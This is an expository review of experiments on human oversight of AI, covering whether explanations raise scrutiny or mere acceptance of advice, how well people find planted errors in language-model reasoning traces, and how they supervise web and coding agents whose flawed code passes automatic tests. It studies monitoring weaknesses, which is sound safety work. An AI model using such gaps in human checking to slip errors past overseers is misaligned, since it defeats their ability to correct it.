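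The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 121 people 12 loan applications each, with AI recommendations that were right for eight. Someone who followed eight recommendations could have decided all 12 loans correctly by rejecting the four wrong ones, or only four loans correctly by rejecting four right ones.

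Signal detection theory measures the two effects separately. One measure is how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, and the other is how much evidence the person needs before agreeing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used the theory in an experiment with 290 people to compare a design that gave a recommendation with one built around weighing hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they required and changed which errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to these changes as novices.

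The last column of the table shows how this can happen. Out of 100 decisions, people who see only the advice reject 15 right answers and accept 25 wrong ones. With mere acceptance, they reject 10 right answers and accept 30 wrong ones. They make 40 errors either way, but with mere acceptance more of those errors come from accepting wrong answers.

### Early evidence for acceptance

The best-known evidence that explanations simply raise acceptance comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). People judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues, summarizing this and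 similar work, point out that even explanations written by humans seemed to have this effect.

The loan experiment by Jakubik and colleagues had a similar result. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw how much weight the AI gave each type of information, and a third saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each choice. The third group followed the AI most often, especially when it was wrong, and tended to be worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

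The result is preliminary, since each person saw only four wrong recommendations and only 121 people were split among the three groups. These explanations were also unlikely to help. A predicted loss mostly repeats the advice not to lend and adds a dollar figure. The importance scores described the model as a whole, so they couldn't show why it had recommended for or against a particular loan. Kim and colleagues' later experiment also found that language-model explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

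Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have not found a general benefit from explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with an AI that explained itself than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, and explanations made no significant difference. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes recent reviews as mixed.

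These pooled results mostly concern performance, so they can't show whether explanations raise scrutiny or acceptance. An average effect of zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they led people to accept more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. Its staff screen out about half the applications before outside judges see them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested GPT-4 as an aid to this screening in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, on 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were connected with MIT Solve and 156 were students or recent graduates.

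A proposal had to meet five criteria. The researchers treated three as objective: the proposal had reached at least the prototype stage, addressed the competition's question and used technology. The two subjective criteria were that the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and that it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals and rejecting 28.

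Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendations, pass-or-fail recommendations alone, and the same recommendations with GPT-4's written reasons. They had two and a half minutes per proposal. The reasons ran to about 200 words, apparently for each of the five criteria. Reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, so few evaluators could have read them all as well as the proposal.

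Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendation, 73% when they saw only the recommendation and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The reasons seem to have made little difference on average, but their effect depended on what GPT-4 had recommended. The percentages in this table are the researchers' statistical estimates.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement without AI advice | With bare advice | With written reasons |
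|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective grounds | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on subjective grounds | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, advice without reasons made evaluators 20.3 percentage points more likely to fail it, and advice with written reasons made them 31.8 points more likely. The reasons made no reliable difference for the other two kinds of recommendation. The effect on subjective rejections was similar for people connected with MIT Solve and for the students.

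This may be because subjective criticisms are harder to check. An evaluator can search an application for evidence of a prototype, but has no comparable fact to look up when GPT-4 writes that a proposal is too weak, so a persuasive argument may have more influence. But evaluators already followed 82% of the objective rejections when the advice came without reasons, which also left less room for reasons to raise agreement.

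### What the clicks can show

The researchers also counted evaluators' mouse clicks in three of the four sessions, leaving out the one with MIT Solve's staff. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on objective grounds and gave reasons, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it. Lane and colleagues see this as early evidence of greater scrutiny. They also suggest that some evaluators may have disagreed first and then clicked through the application to find facts that justified passing it.

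The count covered every click on the page, including clicks on the application itself, so it can't show whether anyone opened or read GPT-4's reasons. The effect size is also easy to misread. The researchers report that when evaluators saw reasons, an increase of one in the natural logarithm of clicks, or about 2.7 times as many clicks, raised the odds of passing a proposal by 33%. But the estimate behind this figure, 0.285, is the difference between the relationship of clicks to passing in this group and the same relationship among evaluators without AI advice.

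To get the actual relationship for evaluators who saw reasons, we have to add the two together. Across the whole experiment, more clicking went with fewer passes, with an estimate of −0.203. If the relationship without AI advice was about the same for these proposals, then:

relationship with reasons = −0.203 + 0.285 = 0.082

change in the odds of passing = e^0.082 ≈ 1.09

The odds would rise by about 9% instead of 33%. The corresponding estimate for bare advice was also positive (0.174) but not statistically reliable. The clicks therefore don't clearly show that written reasons led to more scrutiny than bare advice.

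For subjective rejections, more clicking was associated with more agreement when evaluators saw the advice without an explanation. They may have been looking for the problem that GPT-4 had not described. People can click to confirm a recommendation as well as to challenge it, so a high click count isn't enough to tell which they were doing.

### Did the written reasons make decisions worse?

Greater agreement with GPT-4 could have helped if its advice was right. Testing this required an independent standard, and the researchers' conclusions changed somewhat between versions of the study. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* used ratings from outside judges in a supplementary analysis, which found that evaluators who saw only the advice chose better proposals than either those who saw no advice or those who also saw the reasons for it.

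The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reported more favourable results for explanations. Evaluators did better with either form of AI advice than without it, though explained advice was no better than bare advice. In the 2026 version, explained advice again showed no benefit. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes that version's conclusion that bare recommendations improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the 2026 version measured decision quality against the judgement of four human experts.

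All three versions report that advice alone helped and that adding reasons did not help further. They differ on whether advice with reasons was still better than no advice. All three describe the same experiment with the same 228 evaluators, so they don't count as three independent results.

The 2026 version also reports that evaluators given written reasons passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. By the test above, this is mere acceptance of GPT-4's rejections, because evaluators followed both the correct and the incorrect ones more often. The paper describes a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI.

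Whether this is a bad trade depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Evaluators passed 68% of proposals without AI advice and 57% when the advice came with reasons, while MIT Solve usually passes about half. A busy organisation might welcome the stricter screening, but one looking for unusual ideas might not. The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard for subjective quality, and because GPT-4 rejected only 28 proposals, the results could depend heavily on a few of them.

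### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations often failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of a reading-comprehension experiment in which people could work through the passage themselves or examine the AI's explanation. The two were equally hard, so many people simply accepted the AI's answer.

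The effort of finding out whether the AI is right is the verification cost. In a simplified version of their account, a person can accept the answer, do the task alone, or check the explanation and do the task alone only if the check reveals an error:

value of accepting = AI accuracy × reward

value of working alone = reward − effort of the task

value of checking = reward − effort of the check − (AI error rate × effort of the task)

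In the invented examples below, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a correct answer is worth 100 seconds of effort to the person. Working alone always gives the right answer, and a check always exposes an error. The value of each choice is in seconds.

| Task | Accept | Work alone | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: 10 seconds to solve, 5 to check | 80 | 90 | 93 |
| Hard maze: 60 seconds to solve, 5 to check | 80 | 40 | 83 |
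| Hard reading question: 60 seconds to solve, 60 to check | 80 | 40 | 28 |

On the easy maze, people do best to engage with the task even without an explanation, so adding one can't reduce overreliance much. On the hard maze, it is better to accept the AI's answer when there is no explanation, but better to check it when there is one. On the reading question, the explanation takes too much work to be useful.

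Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, explanations made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. In the next two, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. In the fourth, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

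The last experiment measured how people traded effort against money. They valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand and when the maze was harder. Together, the experiments show that overreliance can change with incentives and design, which suggests that people don't always take an explanation as a reason to stop thinking.

The main drawback is that mazes are unusually easy to check. If an AI draws a route through a wall, anyone who follows the line can see the mistake. The explanations at MIT Solve gave no comparable way to judge whether a proposal was good enough.

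The simplified model also assumes that people notice an error when they check. In the Berlin experiments, some people opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. If checking caught only half the errors in the hard-maze example, checking would be worth 79 seconds, slightly less than accepting the answer without checking.

### Does the explanation make the answer checkable?

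Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for decisions only insofar as it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. A clear account of how the AI reached its answer isn't enough. They also argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes verification easy. A bank employee, for example, can verify that an applicant has a large debt, but no explanation can show whether the applicant will repay a loan next year.

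This helps explain why explanations worked for mazes but not for proposal screening. However, people can sometimes use an explanation without being able to verify the answer. In Chan's experiment with the employment gap, the AI's reason could help participants make a better bet without proving whether the applicant had repaid. Fok and Weld could reply that this is partial verification. Their argument would then cover more explanations than it first seems to, including those that expose a bad reason without proving an answer.

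Readers must also be able to interpret the evidence to benefit from a checkable explanation. The card that directed people back to a chest X-ray led them to compare the image with the advice more, but they rejected wrong advice hardly any more often. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes skin cancer research in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

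Explanations don't always help experts, though. DHInsights, a digital-health site, describes an experiment in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This could help with oversight if doctors seek a second opinion when unsure, even though the explanations didn't clearly help them reject bad advice.

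Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the person's strategy. Suppose that an AI is right 90% of the time, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and the person can't check the AI's answers. Following the AI is a sensible strategy, but the person overrelies, judged by outcomes, in the 10% of cases where the AI is wrong. Those cases don't show carelessness, because nothing on the screen could have revealed the errors.

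### Making people think first

If people accept advice because that is easiest, designers can add obstacles to accepting it, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment where 199 people made choices about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to request the AI's advice, some had to decide before they saw it, and others had to wait for it.

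People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. But they also followed correct advice less often, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note. By the test for scrutiny, at least part of the effect was therefore general distrust. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, who may have needed the help more.

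Some MIT Solve evaluators asked for a similar change after the experiment. They wanted to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation, although Lane and colleagues warn that this could take more time and effort. Answering first also doesn't ensure that people will read the explanation. All participants in Spillner and colleagues' drop-out experiment answered first, and most still missed the instruction hidden in the explanation.

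A more recent approach is to intervene only when someone seems to trust the AI too much or too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. They learned the correct answer after each question and rated how much they trusted the AI.

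When the AI disagreed with a doctor's first choice, the doctor's previous trust rating helped predict whether they would switch. Doctors switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI argue for its answer when users' trust was low and give reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance, but not underreliance. This supports the earlier finding that slowing people down can make them accept fewer wrong answers, but suggests it does little to help them recognise right ones.

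Timing the explanations is difficult because an argument for the AI's answer helps someone who trusts it too little but may harm someone who already trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason relied on participants' own trust ratings and could not accurately predict high or low trust from how people used the system. At work, rating their trust after every decision would annoy overseers, who might not find out for months whether the AI had been right. The groups were also small, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

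Showing the AI's confidence is a simpler alternative to explanations, but the evidence for it is uncertain. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's errors when shown explanations and 37.5% when shown the probability that its answer was right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers blamed persuasive explanations for the lower rate. In August 2026 they revised the paper to report that the differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single strategy works for every task.

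A p-value of 0.055 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result doesn't show that confidence scores and explanations work equally well. To know whether confidence scores raised scrutiny, we would also need to compare how often people rejected right answers, as well as how often they caught errors.

### Learning as a sign of engagement

People who think through an explanation may remember something from it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) therefore measured whether people who made nutritional decisions with simulated AI help learned anything they could use later without it. Such learning provides evidence about engagement that a click or a single correct answer cannot.

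In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing. In the second, they made an initial choice before seeing either. People made better decisions with the AI's help in both experiments, but they didn't learn. In the third, people saw an explanation without a recommendation and had to work out the answer themselves. They made better decisions and also learned.

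The explanations were evidently clear enough to learn from, so the lack of learning in the other two experiments suggests that people didn't think much about the explanations there. The second experiment also suggests that committing to an answer first isn't enough to make people think about an explanation. Once they saw the AI's recommendation, they could correct their answer without working through the reason.

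Withholding the recommendation has a drawback for oversight: the person makes the decision instead of reviewing the AI's, which may use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The design also doesn't show whether people would catch a wrong explanation, since someone can study a false statement carefully and still learn it as true.

A lack of learning is harder to interpret outside such an experiment. An expert may check an explanation thoroughly and learn nothing because they already know the facts. A reviewer might confirm that a cited figure matches its source and have no reason to remember it. Learning is most useful as a measure when people are new to the task and the explanation contains a general principle they can apply to later cases.

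Researchers have since begun to adjust AI help to the person and the situation. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes tests on more than 1,000 people in which a system that used reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and reward, helped people make more accurate decisions. The school presents the system as a possible answer to a cycle in which people who rely too much on AI learn less about the subject. An overseer who learns less would also be less able to check the next explanation.

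## Reading a language model's reasoning: can people find the error when asked to look?

A language model's reasoning trace can be far longer than the explanations in the decision experiments. Readers also have to check it differently from a bar chart, which shows what features counted towards an answer, because a trace reads as an argument in which later steps build on earlier ones. They have to judge each step and whether it follows from the steps before it. One wrong step can make the rest of the trace wrong, or the model may correct the mistake further down.

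*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that averages more than 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per maths question. That is roughly 11,000 English words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Many users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, so they can't find an error that the summary leaves out. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed chatbot users a summary, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text.

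In most of the experiments below, researchers told people to look for errors or study the trace. The results show what people can do when asked, but not whether they would read a trace unprompted.

### Do people open the reasoning at all?

No published study appears to have logged how often users open the reasoning that a model displays, but there are a few self-reports. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people who used chatbots more than once a week how often they reviewed the reasoning. Two said never, nine said in one to three of every ten uses, two said about half the time, two said most of the time and one said always. These figures may be too high, since people say they check a chatbot's sources more often than click logs show.

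The closest logged data on how often people open a reasoning panel is how often they click on links to sources. In the 308-person experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 people never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. People might open a reasoning panel more often because it takes less work than opening a web page, but they may also have less reason to, since it contains only the model's own account.

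### One answer in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in otherwise correct reasoning traces and asked 50 people to find them. GPT-5 had produced the traces while answering school arithmetic problems, factual questions with supporting text, and logic puzzles. The researchers recruited the participants through class announcements at their university.

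For each problem, the model produced its answer in six formats. The researchers kept only problems it solved correctly in all six, then edited some traces to contain one wrong calculation or one false premise. In the error-finding task, each participant saw a single problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in some of them. For each trace, the participant picked the step with the error, said there was none, or said they couldn't tell.

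| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps chosen by majority vote over several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan first, then solve | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

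More people preferred the plan-then-solve format than any other, yet they located only 57.1% of the errors in it and often thought correct traces contained errors. They did best on both measures with plain steps. Lim and colleagues suggest that added structure can hide errors or draw attention to the wrong place. A plan, for instance, adds text to read but no calculation to check.

The percentages rest on few judgements, because each person judged each format only once in this task. The 95.5% is consistent with 21 correct answers out of 22, and the 57.1% with 12 out of 21. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are consistent with two and five out of 26. If these counts are right, chance could easily explain the difference in false alarms, but is a less likely explanation for the difference in locating errors. Each of these two formats also had only six different flawed traces, so one unusually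 hard trace could have changed the result considerably.

Participants were better judges of the formats than Lim and colleagues imply. The researchers note that the format participants most often chose as best for critical evaluation, the series of smaller problems, had the highest false-alarm rate. But participants also located 90.5% of the errors with it, the second-highest share for any format. The mismatch between preference and performance is much clearer for the plan-then-solve format.

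The 95.5% is probably close to the best people can do. The traces averaged 3.79 steps, and a student could solve many of the problems without help. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had just read a correct version knew the right answer and could find the planted error by comparing the two.

Locating a wrong step also doesn't require understanding how the whole argument fits together. Participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a trace had actually influenced a later one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

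### Where plain text did worst

Another experiment with planted errors seems to contradict this result. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten solutions each to school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained an error. Students who read plain text located 66.1% of the errors, compared with 85.2% for those who saw the steps as an interactive graph and about 80% for those who used two other interactive displays.

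Students also judged whether each solution was right, and were correct 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with the graph. Calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%, so locating the error is the better test. The paper reports the same overall test result for right-or-wrong judgements, error location and response time, which is apparently a mistake. The separate comparison of error location between the graph and plain text still strongly favours the graph.

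The two experiments compared plain text with different alternatives. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how it looked. Their graph came with a short summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning text by prompting the model in different ways. Plain steps therefore did better than texts with an added plan or template, but worse than displays that made the same steps easier to compare with the problem.

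This fits the earlier finding that people check more when checking takes less effort. But the graph, the colours and the summary were tested together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

### Steps that are missing

Lim and colleagues planted errors that a reader could see on the page. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also tested reasoning with a necessary step missing. They showed each of 800 online workers one case, with an image, a short moral scenario, and a model's verdict and reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

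| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People reported an error only 24 percentage points more often when a step was missing than when the reasoning was sound. To notice an omission, they had to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues accept that some people may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. They also found that omissions were the most common error in the reasoning of six current models, although another AI model made most of those judgements.

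AI checkers had the same weakness. With a general instruction, one found 31% of the omissions. When the researchers asked it specifically about missing premises, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the sound cases. A more specific instruction might help people too, possibly with a similar increase in false alarms, but nobody tested this.

Summaries leave out steps by design, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary omitted it.

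Participants also reported errors less often when the reasoning sounded confident (40.5% of cases) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, these percentages are close to the average of the four rows in the table, so they appear to include cases without an error. Part of the difference could therefore be fewer false alarms when the reasoning sounded confident.

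People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. They may have read less closely, much as people in the drop-out experiment decided faster when the AI agreed with them. But participants answered the question about errors first, so finding an error could also have lowered their agreement.

### Easier to read, but is it easier to check?

Raw traces are tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) split 100 people into four groups of 25. Each group saw five questions about the timing of events, with answers and one kind of reasoning. The first group read raw traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. The second read summaries of such traces and the third read explanations based on them, both written by another model. The fourth read verifiably correct traces, which a program built by extracting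 the relevant facts from the source passage.

| Average rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Verifiably correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step (higher is better) | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The correct traces were the easiest to follow and the least mentally demanding, but people found summaries less frustrating and reported less effort with both summaries and explanations.

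Bhambri and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find an error, and the summaries and explanations came from traces that reached the right answer. The ratings therefore show that people find a summary of good reasoning pleasant to read. A summary of bad reasoning might be just as pleasant, especially if it leaves out the model's mistake.

Participants in the study by Pang and colleagues also found the raw text of a model's reasoning hard to read. The reasoning was about personal dilemmas, such as whether to step in when ageing parents struggle with money. One participant spent less than a minute skimming the raw text and said it took a lot of effort to follow. The researchers also showed participants the reasoning as a tree that paused at intervals to prompt them for their views. Participants said the tree made the reasoning easier to understand, but compared with the raw text, seven of the 16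 felt more cautious about the model's final response and seven felt less cautious.

### Displays for long traces

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, which uses a second language model to divide a reasoning trace into phases and summarise each one. Readers can open a phase to see the original text. The study compared two versions, one with nested blocks and one with a timeline, against the raw trace. Eighteen people used all three formats, with a different problem for each.

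The displays helped people understand what the model had done. On a scale from 0 to 2, their descriptions of its strategy had a median score of 1.5 with either display and 1.0 with raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". Participants also reported a lower workload with the displays, although only the difference between the blocks and raw text was statistically reliable.

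The displays did not help people judge whether the answer was right. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Felder and colleagues attribute the high scores to easy questions. One was about how many hair clips someone had sold in two months, which a participant could work out without reading the trace. The displays might still help with harder problems, but this experiment could hardly have shown a benefit because almost everyone was already right with raw text.

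Much of the length of the reasoning traces came from the model checking and revising its own work, which took up 88.3% of the steps in a trace about the number of years between two historical events. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems before it began rechecking. Some people became more doubtful when a trace showed hesitation and repeated checking, even though such a trace can still lead to a correct answer.

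Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models and heard similar complaints. Three said the example trace was too long or lacked a summary. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One of the nine found the repetition useful and looked for errors where the model kept returning to the same point.

The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which checks factual claims against web sources and tests logical steps with a theorem prover, a program that can determine whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The system marks suspicious steps in red and draws lines to later steps that depend on them. On 13 annotated traces, it found about 80% of the errors on average (its recall), but only about 31% of the steps it marked were real errors (its precision). For a trace with ten errors, this means roughly:

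steps marked = errors × recall / precision = 10 × 0.80 / 0.31 ≈ 26

The user would have to sort eight real errors from 18 false alarms, and the system would miss two errors. Checking the marked steps could still be quicker than searching a hundred steps unaided. But a person who trusts the red marks may stop looking elsewhere, like the inspectors who searched less of the chocolate mould once a box marked one bar.

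Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two reasoning traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The researchers conclude that it works better than plain text, but they did not give anyone plain text for comparison or report how many errors participants found. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Another could not tell which steps were connected once many lines crossed.

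### From four steps to a hundred

The 13 traces used to test ReasonDiag contained 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. Students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues took an average of 65 seconds to check a plain-text solution of four to seven steps, or about 12 seconds per step. At that pace, checking a trace of 100 steps would take about 20 minutes.

Even a low false-alarm rate could become a problem at this length. With plain steps, people in the experiment by Lim and colleagues wrongly saw an error in 7.7% of correct traces, which had about four steps. Suppose that each further group of four steps carries the same risk:

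chance of no false alarm in 4 steps = 1 − 0.077 = 0.923

chance of no false alarm in 100 steps = 0.923^25 ≈ 0.13

A reader would then raise at least one false alarm in about 87% of correct 100-step traces. Real readers would probably get tired and start skipping steps, which would reduce the false alarms but make them miss more errors.

Checking a long trace is also a different task. A planted error is a single wrong step, and people in the experiments by Lim and Zhou were told to look for one. An overseer doesn't know whether a trace contains no errors or several, and the model may correct some of them later. The problems may also be too hard for the overseer to solve alone, whereas a student who doubts a step in school arithmetic can redo the sum. The high scores on short traces are therefore weak evidence of how well people would check long ones.

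User ratings are not a reliable substitute for testing whether people can find errors. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants were most satisfied with the graph and were also best at finding errors with it. But Lim and colleagues' participants liked the plan-then-solve format best and missed over 40% of the errors in it, and 17 of the 18 people who tried ReTrace preferred its displays, even though the displays didn't help them judge the answers. A company that chose the format users liked best could end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

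## Supervising software agents: gaze, approval logs and interviews

A person who supervises a software agent has to check the argument in its reasoning trace and also its actions, such as the websites it visited, the files it changed and the commands it ran. Some actions are hard to undo, so it matters when the person looks as well as where.

### What an overseer can inspect, and when

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, people asked it how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. The overseer of such an agent can inspect four things.

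| What the overseer sees | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent starts | Find the ticket and pass prices, then calculate the saving |
| Steps | During the run or afterwards | Each page the agent opened, with a description and a screenshot |
| Permission request | Just before a particular action | Whether to pay for tickets |
| Final summary | After the run | The saving, and how the agent worked it out |

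The agent writes the plan before it opens any page, so the plan can't show that a price will turn out to be missing. A permission request comes in time to prevent harm but covers only one action. The steps contain the most detail and take the longest to read, while the summary is quick to read but arrives when the work is done. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that people also be able to pause the agent or take over, and that agents prefer actions people can reverse, such as saving a draft.

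### Code that passes the tests but is wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it closely. Some had skipped the check on purpose, because they were in a hurry or the task mattered little. One called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked closely, for instance when they learned that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article. Interviewees also described prompting an agent and approving its commands for a long time while caring only whether the final result worked.

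The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent flaw, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic tests. In the remaining two, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could not move on until the code passed the tests, but the researchers had told them that the tests covered only basic functions.

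Participants fixed the silent flaw in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The visible failures provide no comparable measure of voluntary checking, because participants had to repair them to continue.

One silent flaw was that code for adding up gym members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily have exposed this. A participant had to read the relevant lines, or test a charge with an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero.

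The researchers traced how far each person got. In the 43 tasks where the flaw survived, people stopped at these points:

| Where the check fell short | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as asking the agent to check the code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but did not recognise it | 5 |
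| Recognised the flaw but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of these 43 tasks, people had therefore done more than the required test. They would have looked careful in a log that recorded only whether someone made an extra check. Unlike the Berlin participants, who knew which readings to check, these programmers had to work out what could be wrong. Most of those who failed never produced the evidence that would have shown the problem.

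### What gaze, pulse and typing revealed

Participants wore smart glasses that recorded their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Neither device reliably indicated whether someone was overseeing the agent well.

Across tasks with silent flaws, people made 147 fixations per minute when they fixed the flaw and 167 when they missed it. But the 16 people who fixed one silent flaw and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded. The reason for the overall difference may therefore be that people who find more flaws also move their eyes less. After the researchers adjusted for time on the task and other factors, the link between fixations and success was uncertain. The measures described eye movement in general, so they could not show whether someone had looked at the faulty line or the requirement it broke.

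The watch readings did not reliably differ between correct code, silent flaws and visible failures, or between flaws that people fixed and flaws they missed. They mainly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. The pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

Typing was more informative. Allowing for the time they took, people typed and moved the cursor about as much with silently flawed code as with correct code. But when they fixed the flaw, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. They were plausibly reading or thinking during those pauses. They also took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed the flaw, compared with 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code.

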